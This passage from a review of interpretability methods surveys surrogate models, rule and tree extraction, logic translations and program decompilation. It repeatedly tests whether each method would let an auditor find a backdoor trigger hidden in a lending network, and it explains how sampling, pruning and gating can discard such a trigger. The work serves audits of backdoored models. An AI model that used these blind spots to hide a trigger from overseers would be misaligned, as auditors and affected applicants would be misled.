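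Gaps were small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which a network can mostly guess from nearby text. They were larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function, where the network has to find a specific earlier item and copy it. One head appears to do much of this copying. Simplifying that head alone cut agreement on repeated words to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in the unseen languages.

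This pattern is discouraging for an auditor because a trigger also depends on one exact item, not on the overall content of the input. However, the evidence comes from small networks, and the gaps did not appear in every test. On a third task, turning short instructions into commands, the gap was small for longer examples, and there was none for new combinations using a verb that had appeared only in isolation during training. Friedman and colleagues also simplified only one component at a time, and they suspect that simplifying a whole mechanism could do more damage.

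### Would broader data close the gap?

Projection and clustering depend on the strings used to fit them, so one remedy is to fit them on more varied inputs. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on language models. Its explainers break a network's internal activity into a large set of recurring features. As inputs became less like the explainer's training data, the network began to use directions that the explainer covered poorly. Lim and colleagues realigned the explainer with about 2,000 unlabeled samples of activity on the new inputs. They used a score that measures how strongly the network's output depends on the features the explainer ranks highest. On prompts designed to make the small language model GPT-2 state falsehoods, the score then rose from 0.74 to 0.96.

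The repair took seconds, but it needs samples of the new inputs. Someone looking for an unknown trigger has none.

Friedman and colleagues point to a second obstacle, which more data would not remove. A feature can be essential on some inputs yet account for very little of the variation in a network's activity, so methods that keep only the largest variation will drop it. The 20-feature example is an extreme case. If its two hidden units are treated as simply on or off, the unit for the 2-of-3 rule is on for half of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and has a variance of 0.25. The unit that detects the trigger is on for only one input and has a variance of about 0.000001. A projection that keeps only the largest direction of variation preserves 99.9996 percent of the total variance and discards the trigger, even if the auditor fits it on every possible input.

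### Surrogates that behave better than the network

One-hot attention also failed to match the original network, but in the opposite direction from projection. It was slightly more accurate than the original on strings with deeper nesting, particularly at the greatest depths. The original often gave the correct bracket the most attention but spread some over other brackets and then predicted wrongly. One-hot attention puts all the attention on the top-scoring bracket, which removes some of these errors. An auditor who tested only the simplified version would therefore miss some of the original network's errors.

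A linear surrogate can hide faults in the same way. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network on only the middle 80 percent of the income range to predict California house prices, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. Fidelity here is R², where 1 is a perfect match.

| Income group | Fidelity (R²) | Typical error of network | Typical error of surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
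| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The network's typical error is 79 percent larger in the highest income group than in the middle one, but the surrogate's is only 17 percent larger. The fidelity score is almost the same in both groups. Someone who trusted that score and used the surrogate's errors to judge the network would miss most of the increase in the network's error.

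In the lowest group, fidelity falls by more than half while the network's own accuracy barely changes. Eshbaugh takes this to mean that the network's behavior there is far from linear. But part of the drop may come from the measure. R² compares the disagreement with the spread of the network's predictions, so if the network predicts similar prices for most low-income homes, even a modest disagreement lowers the score.

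### Where in the input space the surrogate is wrong

A *local* surrogate is a simple model meant to describe a network only in the neighborhood of one input, for example to explain why one loan was refused. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a smaller neighborhood generally allows a simpler surrogate or a more faithful one. The neighborhood's size also affects the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a feature counted in favor of an outcome in a large neighborhood and against it in a smaller one around the same input.

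Fidelity can vary a good deal even within a single neighborhood. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small network to separate two groups of points on a plane and chose 50 points where it gave both classes almost equal probability. Burger generated 3,000 inputs around each point and fitted a local surrogate to the classes the network assigned them, then generated 4,500 more to compare the two models' probabilities.

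| Distance from the chosen point | Share of test inputs | Mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| whole neighborhood | 100% | 0.0536 |

The overall figure is the average disagreement across the three regions, weighted by each region's share of the test inputs, just as overall fidelity is a weighted average over ordinary and trigger inputs. Disagreement near the chosen point is twice the overall figure, but few test inputs fall there. At the point itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. So these surrogates were least faithful around the input they were meant to explain. Burger picked points where the network's answer flips from one class to the other. These are probably hard cases, and a surrogate might be more faithful around an input well inside one class.

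Made-up inputs can also describe people who cannot exist. On census records, Burger found that two standard ways of generating inputs produced impossible values about 73 percent of the time, mostly negative capital gains or losses. A fidelity score computed on such inputs mainly measures agreement on impossible cases. An auditor might still want to test some of them, because an attacker could conveniently use an impossible value as a trigger if the input form accepts it, but should score them separately. In a further experiment, Burger found that surrogates with similar fidelity can also give different pictures of the same model.

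The choice of test inputs can make a surrogate look much more faithful than it is, as work on image classifiers shows. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) extracts scorecards from a vision transformer. A card for "school bus" gives points for parts such as wheels or rows of windows if they cover enough of the picture, and classifies the picture as a school bus if the points reach a set total. Across twenty randomly chosen classes, the cards' average fidelity was 98.4 percent, with equal weight given to images the network assigns to the class and images it doesn't.

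Most of the rejected test images were random photographs, which are easy to reject, so Tredowicz and colleagues also looked at images from the five classes that the network represents as most similar to the target class. The cards rejected only 62 percent of the look-alikes that the network rejected. For beagles, the figure was 16 percent, and it rose to only 31 percent with cards that can also subtract points.

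People who study a surrogate repeat its mistakes. Tredowicz and colleagues showed participants a scorecard with six solved examples and asked them to predict the network's yes-or-no answers on new photographs. Participants were right 60.4 percent of the time overall, but only 30 percent of the time on photographs where the card and the network disagreed, because they followed the card.

### A fidelity estimate for each leaf

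If fidelity varies across the input space, a surrogate could have several scores instead of one. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) attaches a separate fidelity estimate to each leaf of an extracted decision tree.

The share of training examples in a leaf for which the network gives the leaf's answer overestimates how often the two will agree on new inputs, because the tree was built to fit those same examples. Johansson and colleagues build the tree from two thirds of the data and keep the rest for calibration. They run the held-out examples through both the tree and the network, then adjust each leaf's estimate to match the agreement they observe. They pool leaves where necessary so that a leaf with a higher original estimate never ends up below a leaf with a lower one. For each new input, they make the adjustment twice, once assuming the network will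 answer yes and once assuming it will answer no. The two results form an interval, which is wide when few held-out examples support it.

Across 25 data sets, the uncalibrated trees' fidelity estimates were too high by 6 percentage points on average, and by 19 on the worst data set. After calibration, the average error was below one point.

Johansson and colleagues also extracted a tree from a network with five hidden layers that predicts whether a molecule blocks a certain liver enzyme. One leaf predicts no blocking for molecules with a low value on a standard measure of solubility, and its estimated fidelity is between 96.1 and 100 percent. Another leaf's estimated fidelity is between 45.1 and 65.6 percent, so it is little better than a coin toss at matching the network. With only a single score for the whole tree, a chemist could not tell which of these leaves to rely on and which to ignore.

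The method corrects the optimism and shows large regions where fidelity is low. It tells a user the average fidelity over all the inputs that reach a leaf, but not how well the tree approximates the network "for every instance", as Johansson and colleagues claim. In the 20-feature example, 524,288 inputs reach the "refuse" leaf of the 2-of-3 tree. If 1,000 calibration inputs reach it and the trigger is not among them, the method gives an interval from 99.9 to 100 percent. That interval correctly includes the leaf's true fidelity, 99.9998 percent, but does not reveal that the leaf contains the trigger.

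The calibration also holds only while new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. Suppose the lender's applications are evenly spread over all possible inputs until someone starts putting the trigger in one application out of a hundred. About 2 percent of the applications that reach the "refuse" leaf now carry the trigger, and the leaf's fidelity drops to 98 percent, well outside the interval. The interval doesn't change until the lender recalibrates the tree by comparing its answers with the network's on the new applications.

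## Can a network be turned into rules exactly, and at what cost?

Weight-based extraction can avoid sampling, which misses any trigger that no sample contains. For one common kind of network, an algorithm can use the weights to derive rules that give the same answer as the network on every possible input. The rules then have 100 percent fidelity under every distribution, and any trigger must be somewhere in them. However, the rules are enormous in number or, in some formats, very hard to read.

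### Why a finite set of rules is enough

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. From its total t of weighted inputs and bias, a ReLU outputs

ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

A unit is off and outputs 0 when its total is negative, and is on and passes the total along unchanged when it is positive. For any given input, the units that are off drop out and the rest only multiply and add, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula, such as 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. The same formula holds for every input that switches on the same units. Those inputs fill a region with flat sides, because each condition "this unit is on" is a linear inequality. The network is therefore *piecewise linear*, with one formula per region, and each region gives a rule of the form "if these inequalities hold, use this formula". With n hidden units there are at most 2^n on/off patterns, and so at most 2^n rules.

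Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, worked this out for a tiny network with four hidden units, trained to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. (Its units multiply a negative total by 0.3 instead of replacing it with 0, which still gives each unit two linear modes.) Four units allow 16 patterns, but most of them combine conditions that no number can meet, such as being below −1.16 and above 0.32. Five rules remain:

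| Input x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The rules show faults in the network without anyone having to run it. For x between about −0.12 and 0.21, the network outputs negative numbers, although a square can't be negative. The last rule also gives the output far outside the training range. For x = 10, the output is about 32 instead of 100.

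Units with a smoothly curved response have no finite set of linear pieces, so for them this kind of translation is only approximate.

### From units to rules

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, turn ReLU networks with yes/no outputs into rule lists. Their algorithm needs features that take one of a few values, so numbers such as age first go into bins. They illustrate it with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its color (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Each value has its own input, which is 1 if the tomato has that value and 0 if not. The totals of the two hidden units are

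unit 1: 4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5

unit 2: 3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5

The network answers "ripe" when the two units' outputs add up to more than 1.

A tomato has exactly one color and one size, so yellow = 1 − red and small = 1 − medium − big. Substituting these gives

unit 1: 3·red + medium + big − 3

unit 2: red + medium + big − 1

NN2Rules then searches for feature values that determine whether a unit is on. It checks the features in a fixed order, starting here with color. For a red tomato, both totals become medium + big, which is never negative, so both units output medium + big. For a yellow tomato, unit 1's total is at most −2 and unit 2's is at most 0, so both output 0.

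The last step combines the units. For a red tomato the outputs add up to 2 if it is medium or big and to 0 if it is small. For a yellow one they add up to 0. The finished list is

```
if red and medium, ripe
else if red and big, ripe
else not ripe
```

In a deeper network, the algorithm repeats the combining step layer by layer. It never samples an input or consults the training data.

The fixed order makes it quick to combine rules from different units, but it also splits simple rules into many longer ones, because a rule can include a feature only if it also specifies a value for every earlier one. One of Lal and Mithal's data sets has nine features, and the first eight have 54,432 possible combinations of values. A network whose output depended only on the ninth feature would need 54,432 rules, so the length of such a list depends on both the network and the algorithm.

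### What the full list contains

Lal and Mithal tested NN2Rules on networks with two hidden layers, of six and three units. The networks predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a woman uses contraception, whether a nursery school admits a child, and whether a car is acceptable. Each extracted rule list contains only rules for "yes", and an input that matches none of them gets "no".

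| Task | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules that match any training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 |

The full rule lists have 100 percent fidelity by construction. For Adult Income, the list has 12,802 rules to describe nine hidden units, and 12,249 of those rules match nobody in the training data. Writing one rule for each distinct "yes" example in the training data would take only 1,793 rules.

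These networks are also very small. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), weight-based methods are hard to scale because the search space grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

### What pruning removes

The number of training examples that match a rule is its *support*. Lal and Mithal also tested a pruned list, which keeps only the rules with some support. They compared it with a surrogate tree from a simplified TREPAN that learns from the training examples alone. They measured the fidelity of both on all test cases and on the cases where the network is wrong.

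| Task | Tree: all test cases | Tree: network's errors | Pruned list: all test cases | Pruned list: network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.949 | 0.855 | 0.992 | 0.982 |
| Contraception | 0.936 | 0.904 | 0.959 | 0.933 |
| Nursery | 0.984 | 0.875 | 0.985 | 0.531 |
| Cars | 0.951 | 0.385 | 0.945 | 0.538 |

On Cars, the tree agrees with the network on 95 percent of all cases but on only 38.5 percent of the cases the network gets wrong, so someone using the tree to debug the network would miss most of its mistakes.

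The lowest scores probably rest on very few cases. The Cars scores are consistent with 13 network errors (5/13 = 0.385 and 7/13 = 0.538), and the Nursery scores with 32 (28/32 = 0.875 and 17/32 = 0.531). These counts are inferred from rounded figures, but they also match the networks' accuracy if the test sets hold a fifth of the data. With only 13 errors, the difference between the tree and the pruned list on Cars means little. The drop in scores from all cases to the errors alone is harder to dismiss, because it occurs on all four tasks and for both surrogates.

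Pruning removed only 38 of Nursery's 280 rules, the ones that matched no training example. Deleting a rule for "yes" can only turn a "yes" into a "no". So if the count of 32 is right, the 15 network errors that the pruned list does not reproduce must all be children whom the network wrongly admits under the deleted rules. Those 38 rules would then account for almost half of the network's errors on the test set. A backdoor in a lending network would also be a wrong "approve" on an input absent from the data.

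### Finding a trigger in an exact list

For the 20-feature example, an exact list is easy to audit. NN2Rules would produce three short rules for the 2-of-3 part and a fourth rule, with twenty conditions, that covers a single input. The fourth rule is the trigger, and a reader would easily notice it.

A list like the one for Adult Income is much harder to search, because the trigger's rule would be one of about 12,000 rules with no support. Most of the others are probably harmless and extend the network's ordinary logic to combinations that never came up. Many are also likely to be long and narrow, partly because of the fixed feature order, so length alone would not identify the trigger.

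Pruning by support also deletes the trigger's rule, unless somebody planted the backdoor by adding trigger examples to the training data and the auditor prunes with that same data. Those examples then give the rule support, so it stays.

Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely prune the lists to make them easier to understand. This is reasonable for summarizing the network, since the pruned Adult Income list keeps 4 percent of the rules and still matches the network on 99.2 percent of test cases, though 553 rules are a lot to read. But an auditor also needs the deleted rules, because they describe what the network does where the training data gave it no guidance. NN2Rules has already computed them. It would make more sense to read the pruned list for the network's ordinary logic, then have a program search the deleted rules for any that approve applicants the lender's policy would refuse.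 This requires a written policy to check against, but the auditor would have a complete list of candidates.

Other pruning criteria can be worse for preserving hidden behavior. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, turned a network that diagnoses breast tumors into 14 rules and eventually cut them to four. They drop rules that contribute almost nothing across the data and rules whose removal raises accuracy. Removing three rules of the second kind raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.92, compared with 0.94 for the network. One of these criteria would probably remove a trigger's rule, because the rule contributes nothing when the trigger is missing from the data and lowers accuracy when the trigger is present and correctly labeled.

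Alsowail and colleagues also describe their translation as exact, but only the step from a decision tree to logical rules is exact. The tree approximates the network, as they acknowledge, so it may have lost a trigger before the pruning begins.

### How fast the regions multiply

The number of regions depends on the number of units, the number of features and the depth. With two features, each unit in the first layer draws one straight line across the plane, and m lines divide it into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions. For 64 units that is 2,081. With d features the maximum is

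C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from m. For 64 units and ten features it is about 184 billion.

Each further layer can divide every existing region again. Take a layer of two units that computes

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two linear pieces. Feeding the result through an identical layer gives two peaks and four pieces, and each additional layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten such layers contain 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces, even though the network has a single input variable.

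These are worst cases, and a trained network may have far fewer regions. But counting them is computationally hard in general, according to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025). Several existing algorithms move between neighboring regions until they have visited every one, so the computation they need grows with the number of regions.

A surrogate can also explode when the network has few regions. The *parity* function answers "yes" when an odd number of features are on. With 20 features, a network can compute it with one layer of 20 ReLUs. If s is the number of features that are on, the output is

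ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − 2·ReLU(s − 3) + … − 2·ReLU(s − 19)

which is 0 for s = 0, 1 for s = 1, 0 for s = 2, and so on. A tree that asks about one feature at a time needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves. It cannot stop early on any path, because switching a single untested feature would reverse the answer. For the same reason, a rule list needs 524,288 separate rules for "yes".

A tree that can test sums, such as whether more than ten features are on, needs only 21 leaves for parity. Such trees, called *oblique* or *multivariate*, suit ReLU networks because each unit tests a weighted sum. But they can still become enormous. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that a network with M units can represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves.

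### Exact trees

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) presents EC-DT, an algorithm that converts a network exactly into a decision tree. Each level of the tree tests whether one hidden unit is on, working through the network layer by layer. The results so far determine which weighted sum of the original features to test next, and each leaf holds the linear formula for its pattern of on and off units. The paper also presents Extended C-Net, which learns a tree from the last hidden layer and traces its conditions back to the inputs. Extended C-Net produces more compact trees, but EC-DT is more faithful to the network.

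Aytekin's construction follows the same principle and also covers recurrent networks and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Aytekin notes that 64 filters in the first layer imply at least 2^64 branches, about 18 billion billion, before any simplification. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exact tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, and identifies finding and storing all the regions as the challenge.

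Branches whose conditions contradict each other can be removed without changing the output, as in the squaring network. The tree can be simplified further when only the largest output matters, as with a controller that chooses between actions. The algorithm in *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) works out which outputs can still be the largest at a node. Once only one can, further splits would not change the decision.

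More recently, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) described RENTT in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. This method saves far more by building only the branches for on/off patterns that occur in the data. In their measurements, EC-DT's running time grew roughly with the 19th power of the number of hidden units, and RENTT's with a power between 1.3 and 1.5. They estimate that RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes to convert a network with 10,000 hidden units, though it would need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

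The largest network for which Monke and colleagues report a tree size has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and predicts the type of forest on a plot of land from 54 features. Its tree has 7,638,684 nodes, about thirteen for every example in the data set. A complete tree for its 96 hidden units would have 2^96 leaves, or about 8 × 10^28.

RENTT's tree reproduces the network exactly on the data used to build it, and on any other input whose pattern occurs in that data. An input with a new pattern has no path through the tree. Monke and colleagues point out that a user could add the missing path later, but would need to keep the original network to supply the weights.

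Giving no answer is safer than what a pruned rule list does, which is to answer a confident "no" to anything its rules don't cover. In the 20-feature example, the trigger switches on a unit that every other input leaves off, so its pattern is new and RENTT's tree would give no answer. This would alert a user that something was unusual when the trigger arrived, but an auditor who examined the tree beforehand would not find the trigger. To make it visible in the tree, one would have to remove only the patterns that no input can produce. Monke and colleagues mention this option, which would keep the tree exact on unseen inputs, but expect it to take much more time and memory.

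The trees are also very hard to read, because a single question can involve a weighted sum of all 54 features. Monke and colleagues call them too complex to understand and use them mainly to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output. This calculation is exact for a single decision. Their overall scores average it across the regions that contain data, so a trigger outside those regions doesn't affect the scores.

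### Formulas that stay small

Much of this growth comes from writing out every combination of units in full. A surrogate can avoid it by keeping the network's layers.

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, translate each unit into a formula in terms of the layer below. Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values anywhere between 0 and 1, with "not x" defined as 1 − x and "x or y" as x + y, capped at 1. These operations are piecewise linear, so they can reproduce what ReLUs compute. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, two ReLU networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the logic's axioms can be used to turn one network's formulas into the other's. In principle, this means algebra can be used to check whether two networks are equivalent, but the theorem guarantees only that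 a finite derivation exists, not that it is short or easy to find.

Substituting the formulas into one another to get a single formula about the inputs can make the result exponentially long, because each later unit that uses an earlier one needs another copy of the earlier unit's formula. *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) avoids the copying by naming each unit's output and adding conditions that fix its value. For example, to express a third of x, it introduces a variable z and requires that "z or z or z" equals x and that z is at most 1/3. The complete translation is exact for networks with rational weights and with inputs and outputs limited to between 0 and 1, and its size grows only polynomially with the size of the network. In tests on randomly generated networks, the method clearly outperformed two earlier ones whose translations can grow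 exponentially.

An exact translation therefore does not have to be large. But this one stays small because it follows the network unit by unit, and Preto and Finger concede that people may not be able to interpret large formulas. A trigger is present in the formulas much as it is in the weights, but software can work with the formulas. In the 20-feature example, an auditor could use a solver to search for an input that leads to approval with at most one of the first three features on, and the trigger would be the only match.

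*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that deciding whether a given rule holds for every input to a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but every known method for proving that none exists can take exponential time in the worst case, so a solver may take impractically long to finish.

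## Can a network be turned into a short program?

The parity function needs a tree with 1,048,576 leaves for 20 features, but it takes only one line of Python:

```
return sum(features) % 2 == 1
```

If a network has learned a procedure of this kind, an auditor could in principle read all of it in a minute. But the procedure has to be extracted from the weights, which means discarding most of their detail, and a trigger for hidden behavior survives only if something in the method preserves it.

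### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, which trains a recurrent network on a task and automatically turns it into Python. The network reads a list one item at a time. At step i it updates its hidden state h, a short list of numbers, and computes an output y from it:

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i)

y_i = g(h_i)

Here f and g are small feedforward networks. If the hidden state takes only a limited number of values, lookup tables can replace f and g, and the remaining task is to find a short formula for each table.

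MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It searches an ordered list of about 75 million layouts and accepts a network only if it makes no mistakes on 65,536 test examples. The weights of such a network usually look random, partly because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, scaling up the hidden state doesn't change the output if later weights scale it back down. MIPS uses this freedom to put the weights into a simple standard form, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds up the last five numbers it has read, the program extracted without this step was full of constants such as 198 and 483, while the program extracted with it stores five numbers and adds them.

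Next, MIPS runs examples through the network, collects the hidden states and groups them into clusters. Clusters on a regular grid stand for whole numbers. For example, if the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5. Each state then equals 0.2 + 1.5k, with k = 1, 2, 4 or 5, so MIPS can replace the state with k. Clusters may also stand for bits, with four clusters for two bits or eight clusters for three. MIPS then tries every way of assigning bits to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

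The last step searches for formulas. For adding two binary numbers, starting from the lowest digit, MIPS found the method that children learn for decimal numbers. Slightly rearranged, its program is

```
digit, carry = 0, 0
for c, d in zip(s, t):
    digit, carry = carry ^ c ^ d, carry + c + d > 1
    output digit
```

where `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write code from examples, solved 30, but failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 of MIPS's failures come from the extraction. In some, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in a table. In others, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored a continuous quantity that does not fall into clusters. The networks were all small. The largest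 needed a hidden state of 81 numbers, and 16 tasks needed only one.

### A lookup table with missing entries

MIPS trains its own network on a task, whereas an auditor starts with a network that somebody else trained. The auditor could work around this by training MIPS's network on the suspect network's answers. But in the 20-feature example, a test set of 65,536 random inputs has only about a 6 percent chance of including the trigger. If the trigger is missing, a network that has learned only the 2-of-3 rule would pass the test, and MIPS would stop there because it looks for the smallest network that passes.

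If the suspect network is recurrent, the auditor could skip the training and apply the later steps to it directly. Suppose it reads the 20 features in order and keeps track of whether the values so far match the trigger. A random input has a 1 in 2^k chance of matching the trigger's first k values. Among 10,000 sampled inputs, one or two would match the first 13 values, and probably none would match the first 18. The tables would therefore contain only the early part of the chain of states that leads to the trigger.

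An auditor who read the raw tables might find this chain suspicious, but would see less evidence of it in the finished program. No state in the table for g leads from the chain to an unexpected approval, so the shortest formula for the output ignores the chain. The code that tracks the chain then has no effect, and any routine that removes unused variables would delete it.

Michaud and colleagues also used the proof tool Dafny to show that their addition program is correct for binary numbers of any length, including lengths they never tested. This is a much stronger guarantee than a test score, but it covers only the program, not the network, which might behave differently on some inputs.

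*Weights to Code* (2026) extends the idea to transformers, again producing Python. But the extraction depends on a special design, the Discrete Transformer, so it doesn't help with an ordinary network either.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from transformers trained in the standard way. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror what a transformer computes. Their version, D-RASP, begins with two variables, the symbol at each position (`token`) and the position itself (`pos`), and has four main operations:

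- `select` scores every pair of positions by comparing variables at the two places.
- `aggregate` turns those scores into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average a variable over the current and earlier positions.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately.
- `project` converts a variable into a score for each possible next symbol.

The first two correspond to an attention head, and the third to the feedforward part of a layer.

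Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP can reproduce a transformer of the GPT-2 type exactly, on one condition. At several points, a transformer rescales its internal numbers by a step called layer normalization:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β

The division is a problem because it makes each result depend on all the numbers at once, so the result doesn't split into separate contributions. The proof assumes that a constant γ′ can replace it,

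(x − mean) · γ′ + β

without changing the network's output. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues fit γ′ by training and accept the assumption if the altered network still gives the original answer on at least 90 percent of inputs.

The exact program is enormous because it has a separate variable for every path information can take through the layers. With four attention heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each head compares every variable with every other, so the number of lines grows about a hundredfold. The paper's counting formula gives 56 lines for one layer, 2,016 for two, 165,616 for three and 16,201,616 for four. For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, the same formula gives about 6 × 10^32.

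### From 16 million lines to three

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each part of it. They train the gates on sampled inputs to keep the program's output close to the network's while closing as many gates as possible. When a gate closes, they remove that part or replace it with a constant. They expand and prune the program in stages, so they never have to store the full version on disk. They then try to replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "pick the position just before this one".

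The 56-line and 16,201,616-line programs for finding the most frequent character in a string both shrank to three lines, which tally the characters and output the most common one.

Another network reads brackets nested at most four deep and marks which symbols may come next. With clearer names, its program is

```
shares  = aggregate(no selector, token)
allowed = element_wise_op(shares)
scores  = project(allowed, identity)
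answer  = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line averages over everything read so far, which gives the share of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. The second line decides what may follow. Another opening bracket is allowed if

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start markers

A string has exactly one start marker, so this is the same as checking whether the current depth is below four. A closing bracket is allowed if there are more opening than closing brackets so far, and the string may end if the two counts are equal. The last two lines turn the results into a yes or no for each symbol.

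This explains how a network can measure depth using only averages. But the second line still calls a learned function. Huang and colleagues inferred what that function does from its outputs on eleven sample inputs, so it could still contain a special case for some unusual mix of symbols. An auditor who sees a four-line program should check how much of the network's computation remains inside the functions it calls.

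### One input in ten

Huang and colleagues score a program by its *match accuracy*, which is its fidelity on random inputs. They count a decompilation as successful at 90 percent or more and then choose the shortest successful program. This threshold is strict because one mismatch in the scored part of a string fails the whole string, but it still lets the program disagree with the network on up to one input in ten. In the 20-feature example, that would be up to 104,857 inputs if all inputs were equally likely.

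The exact translation would contain any trigger the network has, since it drops nothing. The first risk is the constant γ′, which fits the usual spread of the internal numbers and could be wrong for an input with an unusual spread. The gates are a greater risk. A part of the program that matters only on the trigger has no effect on the sampled inputs, so closing its gate shortens the program without lowering the match score. If some longer program had kept the trigger by luck, choosing the shortest one would discard it. Raising the threshold to 100 percent would not help unless the trigger was among the samples.

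The parts that the gates remove could still be useful to an auditor. Some have weights close to zero and can't do much on any input. Others have large weights but never mattered on the samples, so they are natural places to look for a trigger. An auditor would need software to search through millions of removed lines.

### Transformers that do not decompile

The networks in these experiments had one, two or four layers. Huang and colleagues trained them on strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested and decompiled them on strings of up to 150.

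| Task | Layers, heads per layer | Accuracy, up to 50 symbols | Accuracy, 101–150 symbols | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 4, 4 | 100% | 99.7% | yes |
| Copying a list without repeats | 2, 1 | 100% | 99.1% | yes |
| Copying a list without repeats | 4, 4 | 100% | 0% | no |
| Counting from one number to another | 2, 4 | 100% | 99.3% | yes |
| Counting from one number to another | 1, 4 | 100% | 0% | no |
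| Brackets up to four deep | 1, 2 | 100% | 98.3% | yes |
| Strings without three zeros in a row | 2, 2 | 100% | 100% | no |
| Parity | 4, 4 | 93.9% | 63.2% | no |
| Binary addition | 4, 2 | 50.0% | 0% | no |

The experiments covered 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets). At least one network handled longer strings on eight of the algorithmic tasks, and all eight yielded a program. For the languages, 14 networks handled longer strings, and nine of them yielded a program. The three tasks and three languages on which no network handled longer strings yielded no program.

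Huang and colleagues interpret the failures as a finding about transformers. In their view, a network that still works on longer strings has probably learned a simple procedure, while one that breaks down has probably learned something messier for which no short program exists. They tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect on short strings and poor on long ones. When they compared program and network only on short strings, three of the six could be decompiled. The resulting programs can't explain why the networks fail on longer strings, because their outputs differ from the networks' on those strings.

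The method is awkward to use for auditing because it works best on networks that already behave predictably on unfamiliar inputs. A failure is only a weak warning sign, since the method also failed on five well-behaved language networks. Success isn't reassuring either, because a network that has learned a clean procedure and also carries a trigger would probably decompile easily into a program for the procedure alone. Huang and colleagues did not plant triggers, so this prediction is untested.

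More than one program may match the same network. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on a copying task, varying only their random starting point. Seven yielded programs, which were of three different kinds. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier work showing that one circuit inside a network can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Which program an auditor reads could matter a great deal for a rare input on which the candidates disagree.

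### Proving things about the program

Once a program exists, software can check it far more thoroughly than any test set could. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, developed the first automatic checker for C-RASP, a version of RASP built around counting. A C-RASP program for correctly nested brackets works like this:

```
opens  = number of "(" so far
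closes = number of ")" so far
broken = opens < closes
valid  = (broken has never been true) and (opens = closes)
```

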